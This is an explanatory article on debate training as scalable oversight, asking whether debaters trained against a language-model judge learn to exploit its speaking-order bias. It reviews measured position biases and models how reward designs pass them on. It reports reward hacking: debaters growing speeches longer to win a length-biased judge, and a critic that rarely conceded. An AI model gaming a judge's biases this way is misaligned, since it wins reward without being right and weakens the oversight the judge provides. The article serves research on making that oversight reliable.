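# Do debaters trained against a language-model judge learn to exploit its speaking-order bias?

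## What are debate training and order bias?

In debate training, two copies of a language model, called the debaters, argue before a judge, and the model learns from a reward set by the judge's verdict. The judge can be a person, but in most experiments it is another language model, often a weaker one. Researchers study debate training as a form of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks too hard for the supervisor to check unaided.

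Order bias, which many papers call position bias, is a judge's tendency to favour the debater who speaks in a certain slot, such as first or last, regardless of what that debater says. Many language-model judges have this bias. In debate training, the judge's verdict is also the debaters' reward, so a judge with order bias rewards a debater partly for its slot. Whether debaters learn to exploit the bias is a separate question from whether the judge has it.

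### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) addresses a limit on human feedback. People can train a model by demonstrating tasks they can do themselves, and by rating its attempts at tasks they can't do but can recognise as done well, such as a robot's backflip. But some answers have flaws too subtle for a person to find. A second model could point out the flaw, and if the person couldn't judge that criticism either, a criticism of the criticism might help. Debate continues this chain until it reaches a statement that the person can judge.

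In the game they describe, both agents see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge then reads the exchange and picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its own probability of winning. In their example, a person asks where to go on holiday. One agent answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the person's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The person sees only the line of argument that two strong opponents chose to pursue, not a full list of points for and against each place.

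The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, Irving and colleagues hope that play will settle into an equilibrium, where neither agent gains by changing only its own strategy, and that both agents will then tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They treat whether lying is harder as an empirical question to test in each setting. Their theoretical support is an analogy from complexity theory. A judge that can run only fast checks on a single model's answer can solve problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. The same judge can solve problems in PSPACE if it watches an optimal debate. PSPACE is thought to be a far larger class and includes perfect play in board games of bounded length.

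In their one experiment, which used no language, two agents saw an image of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing pixels to an image classifier that served as judge. One agent was honest and the other lied about which digit it was. Given six random pixels, the classifier was right 59.4% of the time. When the agents chose the six pixels, the honest agent won on 88.9% of images. The agents found their moves by search, so the result is evidence of what near-optimal play looks like, but it is little evidence of what a trained debater would learn.

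### One step of training

Irving and colleagues suggested training debaters through self-play, in which copies of one model take both sides. Self-play keeps the opponents evenly matched, which matters because a much stronger debater might tell lies that the weaker one cannot refute. It also makes the task harder as the model improves, because its opponent improves too.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a training step in which the feedback comes from an AI (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback). A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, acting as "Alice", writes a solution to a competition-style mathematics problem. The same model, acting as "Bob", reads the solution and writes a critique. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and votes on whether Alice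 wins.

The training system collects eight independent votes and takes the share that favours Alice as her reward, *r*. Bob's reward is 1 − *r*. If six of the eight votes favour Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. The two rewards sum to one instead of zero, but this doesn't change the best strategy. To update the model, the system picks one turn at random, samples several speeches for that turn from the same starting point, and plays each version of the debate to its end. The rewards give a policy gradient, a change to the model's weights that makes the higher-reward speeches more likely. Roughly half of each batch trains the model as Alice and half as Bob, and both halves adjust the same weights.

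Apart from penalties for length and formatting, the reward depends only on the judge's votes. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers only to measure progress, because the method is meant for tasks where nobody has them. A speech that wins votes through the judge's error therefore receives the same reward as one that wins them by being right.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, instead used a judge that reports how confident it is in its choice. The reward for a speech is the judge's confidence in that debater's side at the end of the debate. The training update compares two speeches for the same side of the same question and shifts the model towards the one with the higher reward.

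The judge usually stays fixed while the debaters learn. Arnesen and colleagues tuned their judge on human verdicts beforehand, and Kenton and colleagues never updated theirs. Irving and colleagues had warned that training the judge jointly with the agents would assume knowledge of the truth, which debate is supposed to do without. But a fixed judge keeps its initial biases, so the debaters face the same ones at every training step.

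Much of the research on debate involves no training of this kind. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had existing models debate questions about stories that the judge could not read. Language-model judges answered 76% of the questions correctly after a debate, compared with 48% without one. To make debaters more persuasive, the researchers sampled many candidate speeches and kept the one that another model rated most convincing, which does not change the debater's weights. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended such tests to nine tasks and cautioned that their results gave no direct evidence about debate as a training method. When debate is used only to answer questions, a judge's order bias just makes some answers wrong, whereas in training the biased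 verdicts also shape the model that writes the next debate.

### Two designs

In the first common design, the experimenter assigns the two debaters opposing answers. Khan et al. and Arnesen et al. both had one debater defend the correct answer and the other a plausible wrong one. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) still uses this design. Its debater prompt sets three rounds, makes persuading the judge the goal and forbids the debater to concede.

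Assigning answers is a change from the original proposal, in which both agents choose what to argue for and may even agree, so neither has to lie. But it makes the effect of speaking order easier to study. Both debaters have the same kind of task, so an experimenter can swap their sides and speaking slots and compare the results.

In the other design, a proposer offers a solution and a critic attacks it, as Alice and Bob do in the 2026 experiment. The judge decides whether the proposed answer is correct. Training can improve the answer itself, because the proposer chooses it, unlike a debater who is assigned one. But the critic's reward is one-sided. Bob earned more whenever the judge rejected Alice's answer, even though one version of his prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, and by late in training he rarely conceded.

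### Who writes when, and what the judge sees first

Suppose two debaters argue about whether a village built its mill or its bridge first. They can read the village chronicle, but the judge cannot. The mill debater writes that the mill was grinding by 1612 and that no bridge appears in the chronicle before 1630. The bridge debater writes that carts brought the millstones across the river, so a bridge must already have stood. A good reply is that the carts used a ford.

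In a sequential debate, each debater reads the previous speech before writing the next one. If each debater gets one speech and the mill debater goes first, the claim about the carts comes last and the ford may never come up. If the mill debater goes second, it can answer the claim. In a simultaneous debate, both debaters write each round without seeing the other's speech for that round. In a one-round debate, neither can answer the other. In a two-round debate, each can answer the other's first speech but not the second.

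Khan et al. and Arnesen et al. used simultaneous rounds. The 2026 design is sequential because the critic must read a solution before attacking it. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) formally models a mixed format, in which the debaters choose their answers simultaneously and then take turns arguing. Who argues first is random because the second to argue has an advantage. This last-mover advantage arises because the opponent can't reply, and it can exist even when the judge has no bias.

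Simultaneous writing does not remove position from the debate, because the judge still reads one speech before the other. In the 2024 experiments of Kenton and colleagues, Alice's speech stood above Bob's in the transcript even when the two had written at the same time. Arnesen and colleagues randomised that order. "Going first" can therefore refer to quite different things:

| Property | In the mill debate | What it takes to reverse it |
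|---|---|---|
| Speaking order | The mill debater writes first | A new debate, with new speeches |
| Display order | The judge reads the mill speech first | The same speeches, printed the other way round |
| Label | The mill debater is "A" | New names on the same speeches |
| Role | Both debaters defend an assigned answer; in a proposer–critic version, one would propose "the mill" and the other attack it | A new debate, with the tasks exchanged |

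Experiments often change several of these at once. In the transcripts of Khan and colleagues, Debater A always argues for answer A and comes first, so swapping the debaters changes both label and display order. If the verdict changes too, the judge may favor either the first speech or the letter A.

*An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (Liu, Liu and He, 2024) tested some of these effects separately. GPT-3.5 judged debates between people from an online forum. It tended to favour the side listed second in the closing instruction, the side labelled "B" rather than "A", and the side that spoke last. The paper uses "order bias" only for the last of these, which is narrower than the common usage. The sample was balanced so that the side speaking last had won half the debates by audience vote, so the model favoured the final speaker more than the audiences did.

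In proposer–critic debates, a debater's role determines when it speaks. The critic speaks last when there are two speeches, and the proposer speaks last when the format adds a rebuttal. If the critic wins too often, we can't tell from the win rate alone whether the judge favors the final speech, the critic's position on the page, or criticism wherever it appears.

### Order bias and the swap test

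*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early study of using language models to judge chatbot answers, defines position bias as a "propensity to favor certain positions over others". It measures how often a judge keeps its verdict when the two answers change places. The swap test applies the same check to a debate. The judge reads the debate twice, the second time with the display order reversed.

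In the simultaneous version of the mill debate, the judge can read the same two speeches once in each order. If it chooses the mill both times, the order made no difference to the verdict. If it chooses whichever speech comes first, the verdict changed with the order. A single reversal could be chance, since many judges vary a little from one reading to the next, so the test needs many readings or many debates. If the judge picks the mill debater in 70 of 100 readings when the mill speech comes first, and in 50 of 100 when the same speech comes last, then being placed first raises the mill debater's win rate by 20 percentage points.

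Asking the judge again in the same order does not correct for order bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a comparison of language-model judges, found that Qwen 3 8B repeated its own verdicts more reliably than any other judge in the study but was also among the most position-biased, because it made the same mistake each time. Likewise, averaging eight votes on one transcript reduces random variation in the reward but does not reduce any order bias.

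The speeches have to stay the same as well. Khan and colleagues kept position letters and the opponent's name out of the debaters' prompts so that they could swap the speeches without leaving stray references. In their 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues generated new debates for the reversed order, so a changed verdict could also come from changed arguments. Sequential debates are harder to test cleanly because reversing the display puts a reply above the speech it answers, which may simply confuse the judge.

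### A biased judge and a debater that uses the bias

The judge in the example gives the mill debater 20 points more when it speaks first. It would do the same for an untrained debater, and even for a speech written by a person. A gap like this is evidence about the judge, but it doesn't by itself show what a debater has learned.

A debater has learned to exploit order bias when training has changed what it writes in a slot and the change helps it win because of how the judge treats that slot. For instance, the mill debater might learn to start by declaring the matter settled whenever it speaks first, because this judge tends to stick with the first claim it reads. That would be a slot-dependent tactic, a way of arguing that sways the judge more in one slot than in the other. Saving the point about the ford for a final speech is different, because it works by leaving the bridge debater no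 chance to answer and could work on a judge with no order bias.

Debaters can learn to exploit a judge's other biases. Kenton and colleagues found in 2026 that, in early runs without a word limit, the critic's speeches grew much longer and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. But a debater controls the length of its speech, whereas in these experiments it does not choose its speaking slot, so training can at most change what it writes in the slot it is given.

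## How strongly do judges favour one position in a debate?

Text order barely affects some judges, but it determines most of the verdicts of others. Researchers have measured this mainly on pairs of separate answers to one question, because they still make sense when swapped, and less often on debates. In both cases, the texts come from people or models with no training against the judge.

### Measuring the bias on pairs of answers

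Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, collected more than 150,000 verdicts from 15 judges in the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families. The paper appeared at a conference in December 2025, but its judges date from 2023 and 2024. The questions came from MT-Bench, which covers general chat tasks, and DevBench, which covers software development. For each question, the judge compared one model's answer with a fixed baseline answer, then compared the same two answers in the opposite order.

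The study uses three measures. Repetition stability shows how much a judge varies by chance. The judge reads an identical prompt three times, and the score is the share of readings in which it gives its most common verdict. Position consistency is the share of pairs for which the judge picks the same answer in both orders. Preference fairness gives the direction of the bias, from −1 for a judge that always picks the first answer to +1 for a judge that always picks the second.

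Suppose a judge reads 100 pairs in both orders. In 70 pairs it picks the same answer each time, in 24 it picks whichever answer comes second, and in 6 it picks whichever comes first. Its position consistency is 0.70. The published formula for preference fairness weights the 24 and the 6 by their shares of the inconsistent pairs and then rescales the result, but the algebra reduces to a simple difference:

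preference fairness = (24 − 6) / 100 = 0.18

If the judge declares no ties, preference fairness equals the slot gap. Each of the 70 consistent pairs gives one win to each slot, so the second slot gets 70 + 48 = 118 of the 200 verdicts (59%) and the first gets 82 (41%), a gap of 18 percentage points.

On MT-Bench, Claude 3 Sonnet favoured one position most strongly. Its preference fairness of 0.32 means that the second answer won about 66% of the time, and it kept its verdict in only 59% of pairs when the two answers were swapped. GPT-4 had a preference fairness of 0.02 and kept its verdict in 82% of pairs. Its reversals went about equally in both directions, so a judge can score near zero even when many of its verdicts depend on order.

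Shi and colleagues conclude that these reversals are not random variation, but their figures support this more for some judges than for others. With two options and three readings of each prompt, the chance that two readings disagree is twice the amount by which repetition stability falls below 1. GPT-4o had a stability of 1.00 on MT-Bench, so chance explains almost none of the 24% of pairs on which it reversed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reversed on 18% of pairs, but its stability of 0.96 implies about 8% disagreement by chance, so chance could account for a good part of its inconsistency. These estimates are rough because the researchers measured stability on a small sample of questions.

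### Judges from 2025 and 2026

More recent models still show the bias. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) applied a swap test to 1,120 pairs of answers.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports contradictory verdict rates of 76.2% for Llama 3 8B, 44.4% for Qwen 3 4B and 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. A judge that chose at random between the two answers would contradict itself half the time, or two-thirds of the time if it could also choose a tie. Llama 3 8B exceeded both rates, so its verdicts must have depended on the answers' positions more often than on their content.

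Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is also the judge in the 2026 training experiment by Kenton and colleagues. The 25% figure doesn't apply directly to that experiment, because voting on a single solution is a different task from choosing between two answers. But it shows that the model is sensitive to order in at least one common judging task.

In *Reliability without Validity*, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both gave repeatable verdicts but showed order bias. Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992 and a position-bias score of 0.192, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.988 and 0.125. Qwen 3 8B also had the third-lowest agreement with the correct answers on JudgeBench, a benchmark for judges.

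In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the answer shown first won a majority of verdicts on 21 of 29 questions when GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and on 17 of 29 when GPT-4.1-mini was. Only the GPT-4o-mini result differs significantly from an even split, which is evidence that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer in this test. The four-question difference between the judges could easily be chance, although the paper treats it as substantive.

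Most of these are small or mid-sized models. That makes them relevant to debate, where the judge is often weaker than the debaters.

### Close contests

Shi and colleagues found that judges were least consistent when the two answers were of similar quality. They had no separate measure of quality, so they inferred it from the verdicts. They calculated each model's win rate by counting a consistent win as one and a tie or a reversed verdict as half, and defined the quality gap as the distance between this rate and 50%. Every judge's consistency dipped when the win rate was near 50%.

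Part of that dip is built into the calculation. If a judge reverses its verdict on every pair when the order is swapped, every model gets a win rate of exactly 50%, so the two answers count as equally good even if one is far better. The quality gap can't exceed half the position consistency, so heavy order bias and a large quality gap can't appear together in this data, whatever the answers' actual quality. Measuring quality independently of the judge, for example with expert grades, would avoid the problem.

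Some evidence for the link doesn't have this flaw. Khan and colleagues recorded the probability that GPT-4-Turbo assigned to its chosen answer. On average, the model was less confident when swapping the answers changed its verdict, as one would expect if order mainly affects close decisions. But they had expected its confidence in such cases to be near 50%, and in 25% of cases it was more than 98% confident and still reversed its verdict. Close contests are therefore only part of the explanation. Their human judges also showed more order bias when they had to guess an answer without reading a debate, and so had little else to go on.

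The choice of test material affects how consistent a judge appears. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* used very similar answers, and only GPT-4 kept its verdict in more than 60% of cases when the answers were swapped. In another early study, GPT-4 was consistent on 93% of pairs, and Shi and colleagues suspect that its answers were further apart in quality.

Difficult pairs seem to be rare in ordinary benchmarks. On more than half of the MT-Bench pairs, at least 12 of the 15 judges agreed, and on fewer than 2%, eight or more disagreed with the most common verdict. Debates between two copies of the same model are probably close more often, which is a reason to expect order bias to matter in self-play.

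### Order bias in debates

The most detailed measurements for actual debates come from a 2024 study of online forum debates by Liu and colleagues. They tested both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Their balanced sample contained 1,300 debates of three to five rounds, each with a "Pro" and a "Con" side. A judge that always agreed with the audience would pick the last speaker 50% of the time.

In one study, GPT-3.5 picked the last speaker in 63% to 67% of debates, depending on how the two sides were labelled. GPT-4 did so in 53% to 55%. Both results are statistically significant, but GPT-4's preference is much weaker.

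This comparison uses the audience's verdict as its standard. Before the data were balanced, the audience chose the last speaker in 67.5% of debates, perhaps because voters had an order bias too, or because the last speeches were more convincing when nobody could answer them.

Balancing the sample by audience vote doesn't fully remove this problem. If last speakers usually argue better and votes are noisy, then some last speakers who lost the vote actually argued better, and an unbiased judge would choose them. This might explain all of GPT-4's excess, which is only three to five points, but it is a less plausible explanation for GPT-3.5's.

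GPT-4, like GPT-3.5, favoured the side listed second in the closing instruction. In one comparison, the researchers kept the debates unchanged and either always listed Pro first or shuffled the two names. With the labels A and B, GPT-3.5 changed its verdict in 111 debates when the names were shuffled, and 86 of those changes favoured Pro. GPT-4 changed its verdict in 60 debates, and 54 of those changes favoured Pro.

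Labels could matter even more. When the researchers labelled the sides "1" and "−1" and then swapped the labels, GPT-3.5 picked whichever side was labelled "−1" in 556 debates and whichever was labelled "1" in 33. The label determined more than 40% of all verdicts. With "A" and "B", the model picked whichever side was labelled "B" in 178 debates and whichever was labelled "A" in 59. The effect almost disappeared with "M" and "N", neighbouring letters that people don't usually use to rank things.

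In their debates about stories, Khan and colleagues found that some judges preferred "A", choosing it even after the arguments had swapped places and A stood for the other answer. GPT-3.5-Turbo was the worst affected. A version of GPT-4 without chat training, which they tried as a source of confidence estimates, always chose A. The preference could be for the first speech or for the letter itself. In response, the researchers had the judges read every debate in both orders.

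GPT-3.5 preferred B in one study and A in the other, so a prediction based on either study would have been wrong about the other. The model versions, prompts and debates all differed, so we cannot tell which of these reversed the preference.

### Does reasoning before the verdict help?

The evidence is mixed on whether writing out an analysis before deciding makes a judge attend more to the arguments and less to their order. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared judges with and without such reasoning, measuring how much each judgement changed when the order of the texts changed. It used both the average change and the average squared change, which gives large changes more weight.

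When the judge compared two texts, leaving out the reasoning always reduced the squared measure of order bias, even when it increased the average. This means that judges that reasoned first had more cases of extreme order bias. Reasoning may turn a model's weak initial preference into an extreme one. When judges ranked a whole list of texts, however, those that worked through an intermediate step had the least order bias, and those that wrote the ranking directly had the most.

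In a small pilot, Liu and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to explain its evaluation before naming a winner and not to let the order of the responses affect its judgement. Con was always the second candidate in the prompt, so the model's usual bias favoured Con. With the explanation, its verdicts shifted towards Pro, and by more than when the researchers removed the bias by shuffling the candidates. The researchers think it more likely that the explanation added a new bias towards Pro, which offset the old one. If so, listing Con first would make the two biases add up.

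Discussion between several judge models doesn't reliably remove position bias either. In a worked example from *Judging with Many Minds* (2025), a judge model and a critic model revised their scores over several rounds and still reached a different verdict than in the unbiased version. A single example can't show how often this happens.

### Human judges

Human judges may also favour one speaking position. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about four detective stories. In each debate, one language model accused the true culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Each side gave an opening account, an argument and a rebuttal. Each participant read one debate, without the original story, and then chose the suspect they thought was guilty. The study mainly tested persuasive devices, so in most debates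 one side deliberately used a device such as jargon or extra length.

Participants were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. In the debates without a persuasive device, the figures were 75% and 32%, though only 72 people judged those. The paper argues that its estimate of the order effect is not confounded, because the true side spoke first in half the stories and second in the other half.

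But the order never changed within a story. The true side always spoke first in two of them and always second in the other two, so a comparison between the two orders is also a comparison between different stories. The paper's appendices give several figures that help to assess how much this matters:

| Story | True side spoke | Participants correct | Readers voting guilty: culprit / rival | Model judges correct |
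|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | First | 72% | 1,463 / 289 | 3 of 6 |
| *The Diamond Necklace* | First | 66% | 1,040 / 913 | 2 of 6 |
| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | Second | 51% | 1,161 / 190 | 5 of 6 |
| *The Missing Briefcase* | Second | 29% | 830 / 594 | 3 of 6 |

The accuracy figures cover the 242 participants whose written explanations the researchers analysed. The reader votes come from a website where people had read the full mysteries. The last column covers only the debates without a persuasive device.

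The stories differ in ways that order can't explain. The true side spoke second in both the trophy and briefcase stories, but their accuracy differs by 22 points, which is as large as the whole reported effect of order. The true side spoke first in two of the four stories, and there are only six ways to choose two stories from four, so if order made no difference, the two stories with the highest accuracy would both land in that group one time in six. The paper reports a p-value below 0.001, but its test treats the participants as independent and doesn't account for the small number of stories.

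On the other hand, the reader votes suggest that difficulty alone doesn't explain the gap. 66% of participants got the necklace story right even though its readers were almost evenly split, while participants did no better than chance on the trophy story, which readers found easy. An advantage for the first speaker would produce this pattern, but the evidence isn't conclusive, because participants saw only the facts that the debaters had selected, and that selection may have favoured one side.

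On the four debates without a persuasive device, the model judges were right in 5 of 12 verdicts when the true side spoke first and in 8 of 12 when it spoke second. If the true side simply had a stronger case in the two stories where it spoke first, the models should have done better on those. But with only 24 verdicts, the difference could be chance, and the models may have favoured the second speaker. They chose the first speaker in 9 of 24 verdicts, while people reading the same debates chose the first speaker 71% of the time.

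Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues also found that the side with the persuasive device won 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second. Here the device did appear on both sides of every story. But the difference still depends on how often participants preferred the first speaker across the same four stories, so it has the same weakness.

An effect of order seems plausible, but we can't estimate its size from this study. Showing each story in both orders would have separated the two explanations. This would have been fairly easy, because each model was prompted to answer its opponent's planned accusation rather than the opponent's actual words, so swapping the speeches would have caused little confusion. For the same reason, the second speaker had little of the usual advantage of replying last.

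The human judges in the study by Khan and colleagues showed little order bias when they read debates, about as much as GPT-4-Turbo. The researchers had trained and selected these 21 judges, who could check verified quotations from the text. In the detective debates, online participants each judged a single case after one practice round. Either difference might explain why the results diverge.

### Variation by judge, task and prompt

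The same judge can have a very different bias on different material. Here are some of the results of Shi and colleagues on their two benchmarks, where a positive preference fairness means that the judge favoured the second answer:

| Judge | Consistency, MT-Bench | Fairness, MT-Bench | Consistency, DevBench | Fairness, DevBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
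| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.66 | −0.05 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.84 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | −0.12 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.89 | −0.03 |

Claude 3 Haiku had the most extreme bias, picking the second answer about seven times out of eight on DevBench, excluding ties. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no bias on MT-Bench but had a gap of 22 points on DevBench.

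Across the two benchmarks as a whole, the size of the bias varies more than its direction, although Shi and colleagues emphasise how much the direction varies between tasks. Excluding Gemini 1.5 Flash, which failed to give a usable verdict in 96% of DevBench cases, 10 of the 14 judges favoured the same position on both benchmarks. All four Claude models favoured the second answer. Answer length had very little influence on either measure.

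Changing the prompt can also change which position the judge favours. In the forum debates, GPT-4 favoured the candidate listed second, whereas an earlier study of chatbot answers found that it favoured the first. A judge's score on a general benchmark is therefore a poor guide to the bias that debaters will face in training. The experimenter has to measure the judge's bias on the same kind of debate, with the prompt and labels that the training will use.

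## When does a biased reward change what a debater learns?

A judge with order bias gives higher rewards in one slot than in the other. This affects what a debater learns only if it changes how much higher one speech scores than another, because training compares different speeches the debater could give and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If the bias adds the same amount to the reward of every speech in a slot, the differences between speeches stay the same, and so does what the debater learns.

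A simple model shows when bias in the common types of reward changes what a debater learns. Its numbers were chosen for illustration, and it doesn't describe a real training run.

### A model of the judge

The odds of winning are the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A 50% chance of winning corresponds to log-odds of 0, a 73% chance to 1 and a 27% chance to −1. The logistic function, written σ, converts log-odds back into a probability:

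σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

In the model, the debater in the favoured slot wins with log-odds d + b, where d is how much stronger its argument is than its opponent's and b is the order bias. The debater in the other slot wins with log-odds d − b, with d measured from its own side. "Stronger" only means more convincing to this judge, so a false argument can be stronger than a true one.

In the mill debate, the judge picked the mill debater 70% of the time when its speech came first and 50% of the time when it came last. The log-odds are 0.85 and 0, so d and b are both about 0.42. The mill speech is slightly stronger than the bridge speech, and coming first helps it by the same amount.

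Some real judges have a much larger bias. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* showed simultaneous debates to three open-source judges in both display orders. In one condition, the Qwen judge was right 89.6% of the time when the argument for the correct statement came first and 58.6% when it came second. The Llama judge's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 53.5%, and the Gemma judge's from 94.8% to 29.3%. Half the drop in log-odds gives a b of about 0.9 for Qwen and Llama and 1.9 for Gemma. The conversion is rough because it treats all the debates as equally difficult.

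The examples below use b = 1.5, which is within this range. With this bias, a speech has the following chances of winning:

| Speech compared with the opponent's | Unbiased judge | In the favoured slot | In the other slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker by 1 | 27% | 62% | 8% |
| Equally strong | 50% | 82% | 18% |
| Stronger by 1 | 73% | 92% | 38% |

### When the reward is the log-odds

One early training experiment used the judge's log-odds directly as the reward. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, trained a version of Claude 2 to argue for both answers to questions about a passage that the judge couldn't read. Neither debater saw the other's speech. The judge read both speeches and gave each answer letter a logit, the raw score from which a language model computes the probability of the next word. The rewards were:

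reward for the speech defending A = logit of "A" − logit of "B"

reward for the speech defending B = logit of "B" − logit of "A"

The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so each reward is the judge's log-odds for that side. Radhakrishnan at first added a score from a separate preference model, but it proved unnecessary. Because the reward comes from the answer letters, b would include any preference the judge has for the letter "A" itself.

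Suppose a debater writes a strong speech 60% of the time and a weak one 40% of the time, and that d is 1 for the strong speech and 0 for the weak one. In the favoured slot, the two speeches earn 2.5 and 1.5. In the other slot, they earn −0.5 and −1.5. The strong speech earns exactly 1 more in either slot. In the simplest version of a policy gradient, where a single parameter sets how often the debater writes the strong speech, the expected push towards that speech is:

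0.6 × 0.4 × (difference in reward) = 0.6 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.24

An unbiased judge would produce the same 0.24. The bias adds the same bonus to every speech, and because making one speech more likely makes the others less likely, the effects of these bonuses cancel. So if b is constant and the reward is the log-odds, the bias doesn't change what the debater learns on average.

The bias still adds noise, because each batch contains too few speeches for its effects in the two slots to cancel completely. If the training system compares rewards from both slots with one overall average, a weak speech in the favoured slot looks like a success, and a strong speech in the other slot looks like a failure. When d has a standard deviation of 1, a bias of 1.5 raises the variance of the reward from 1 to 3.25, so the system needs roughly three times as many debates for an equally precise update.

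### Separate baselines for each slot

A baseline is an amount, usually an estimate of the average reward, that the training system subtracts from each reward. Using a separate baseline for each slot removes the noise that a constant bias adds. In the example, the system would subtract 1.5 more in the favoured slot than it would with an unbiased judge, and 1.5 less in the other slot.

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used this method to train language models through self-play on noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and a negotiation game. Moving first is an advantage in noughts and crosses, so the two players have different average rewards even when they share weights. *SPIRAL* kept a running average of the rewards for each role in each game and subtracted it from that role's rewards. Without these separate averages, the models stopped writing out their reasoning after about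 200 training steps. These games have no judge, but the result suggests that noise from unequal positions can seriously harm training.

With the basic policy gradient, any baseline that doesn't depend on the speech leaves the expected update unchanged, for the same reason that a constant b does. A single baseline for both roles therefore doesn't bias the gradient in the statistical sense, although *Breaking the Impasse* (2026), a later paper on self-play, says that it leads to "biased gradients". Separate baselines make the update less noisy, but they don't change its average direction.

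In practice, some training methods limit the size of each update or divide rewards by their spread within a batch, so a constant bonus may not cancel exactly. Radhakrishnan used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits update size. But PPO usually also trains a network to predict the reward from the prompt. If the prompt reveals the slot, this network can learn to predict b, and PPO then subtracts it, much as it would with separate baselines.

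The 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues may have had similar protection. Their system sampled a group of several speeches from each starting point, so all speeches in a group had the same slot. Comparing each speech with its group's average would remove a constant bias. But their algorithm is proprietary, and they didn't publish how it turns rewards into an update.

### When the reward is the probability of winning

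Most of the debate training described so far uses a reward based on probability. In the 2026 experiment, a debater's reward is its share of the judge's eight votes, which on average equals the probability that the judge votes for it. With b = 1.5 and equally strong arguments, the favoured debater would average about 6.5 of the eight votes.

The learning signal is the increase in reward from a small improvement in the argument. If the probability of winning is p, this signal is p(1 − p) for each unit of argument strength. With an unbiased judge and evenly matched debaters, it is 0.25. If the bias gives one speaking slot 82% of the wins, the signal falls to 0.15 in both slots. An improvement of 0.1 units would then raise the probability of winning by about 1.5 percentage points instead of 2.5.

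This overstates the practical loss, because lopsided votes also vary less by chance. If that variation were the only noise, measuring an improvement equally precisely would take about 1.7 times as many debates with the biased judge.

The bias also changes which debates have the most influence on training. The signal is largest when the judge is undecided, which under this bias happens when the favoured debater's argument is weaker by 1.5. If its argument is stronger by 1.5, it already has a 95% chance of winning, and its signal is only 0.05, compared with 0.15 under an unbiased judge, so it gains little from making a good argument better. But a stronger argument still gets more reward in both slots, so the bias slows improvement without reversing it.

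### When only the verdict counts

Suppose the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0, and the judge always picks the side with positive log-odds. With b = 1.5, the favoured debater wins whenever the arguments differ by less than 1.5.

The bias can remove the learning signal completely. A debater in the unfavoured slot still loses if it improves its argument from equal to stronger by 1, and a debater in the favoured slot still wins if it lets its argument become weaker by 1. When the training system samples several speeches in such a contest, they all earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour any of them. Only a lead of more than 1.5 in the unfavoured slot changes the result.

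Using the share of several votes as the reward doesn't help if the judge almost always gives the same verdict on the same debate, as some judges do. The share is then nearly always 0 or 1, so the reward behaves like a single verdict.

### When the model imitates winners

Some self-play methods learn only from selected games. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024) used filtered behaviour cloning, in which two copies of a model play many games and the model then imitates the high-scoring ones. *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (2024) gives a reason to concentrate on successful games, reporting that learning from worse-than-expected moves could make training unstable and damage a model's general language ability.

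If a biased judge selects the debate speeches that the model learns to imitate, even a constant bias changes what the model learns. A speech that is weaker by 1 wins 62% of the time in the favoured slot and 8% in the other, so it is about eight times as likely to enter the training data from the favoured slot.

If one argument in a set of debates is always stronger by 1 and appears in each slot half the time, about 77% of the winning speeches come from the favoured slot. The weaker speech accounts for 40% of the wins from that slot and 17% of the wins from the other. With an unbiased judge, it would account for 27% of the wins from each slot.

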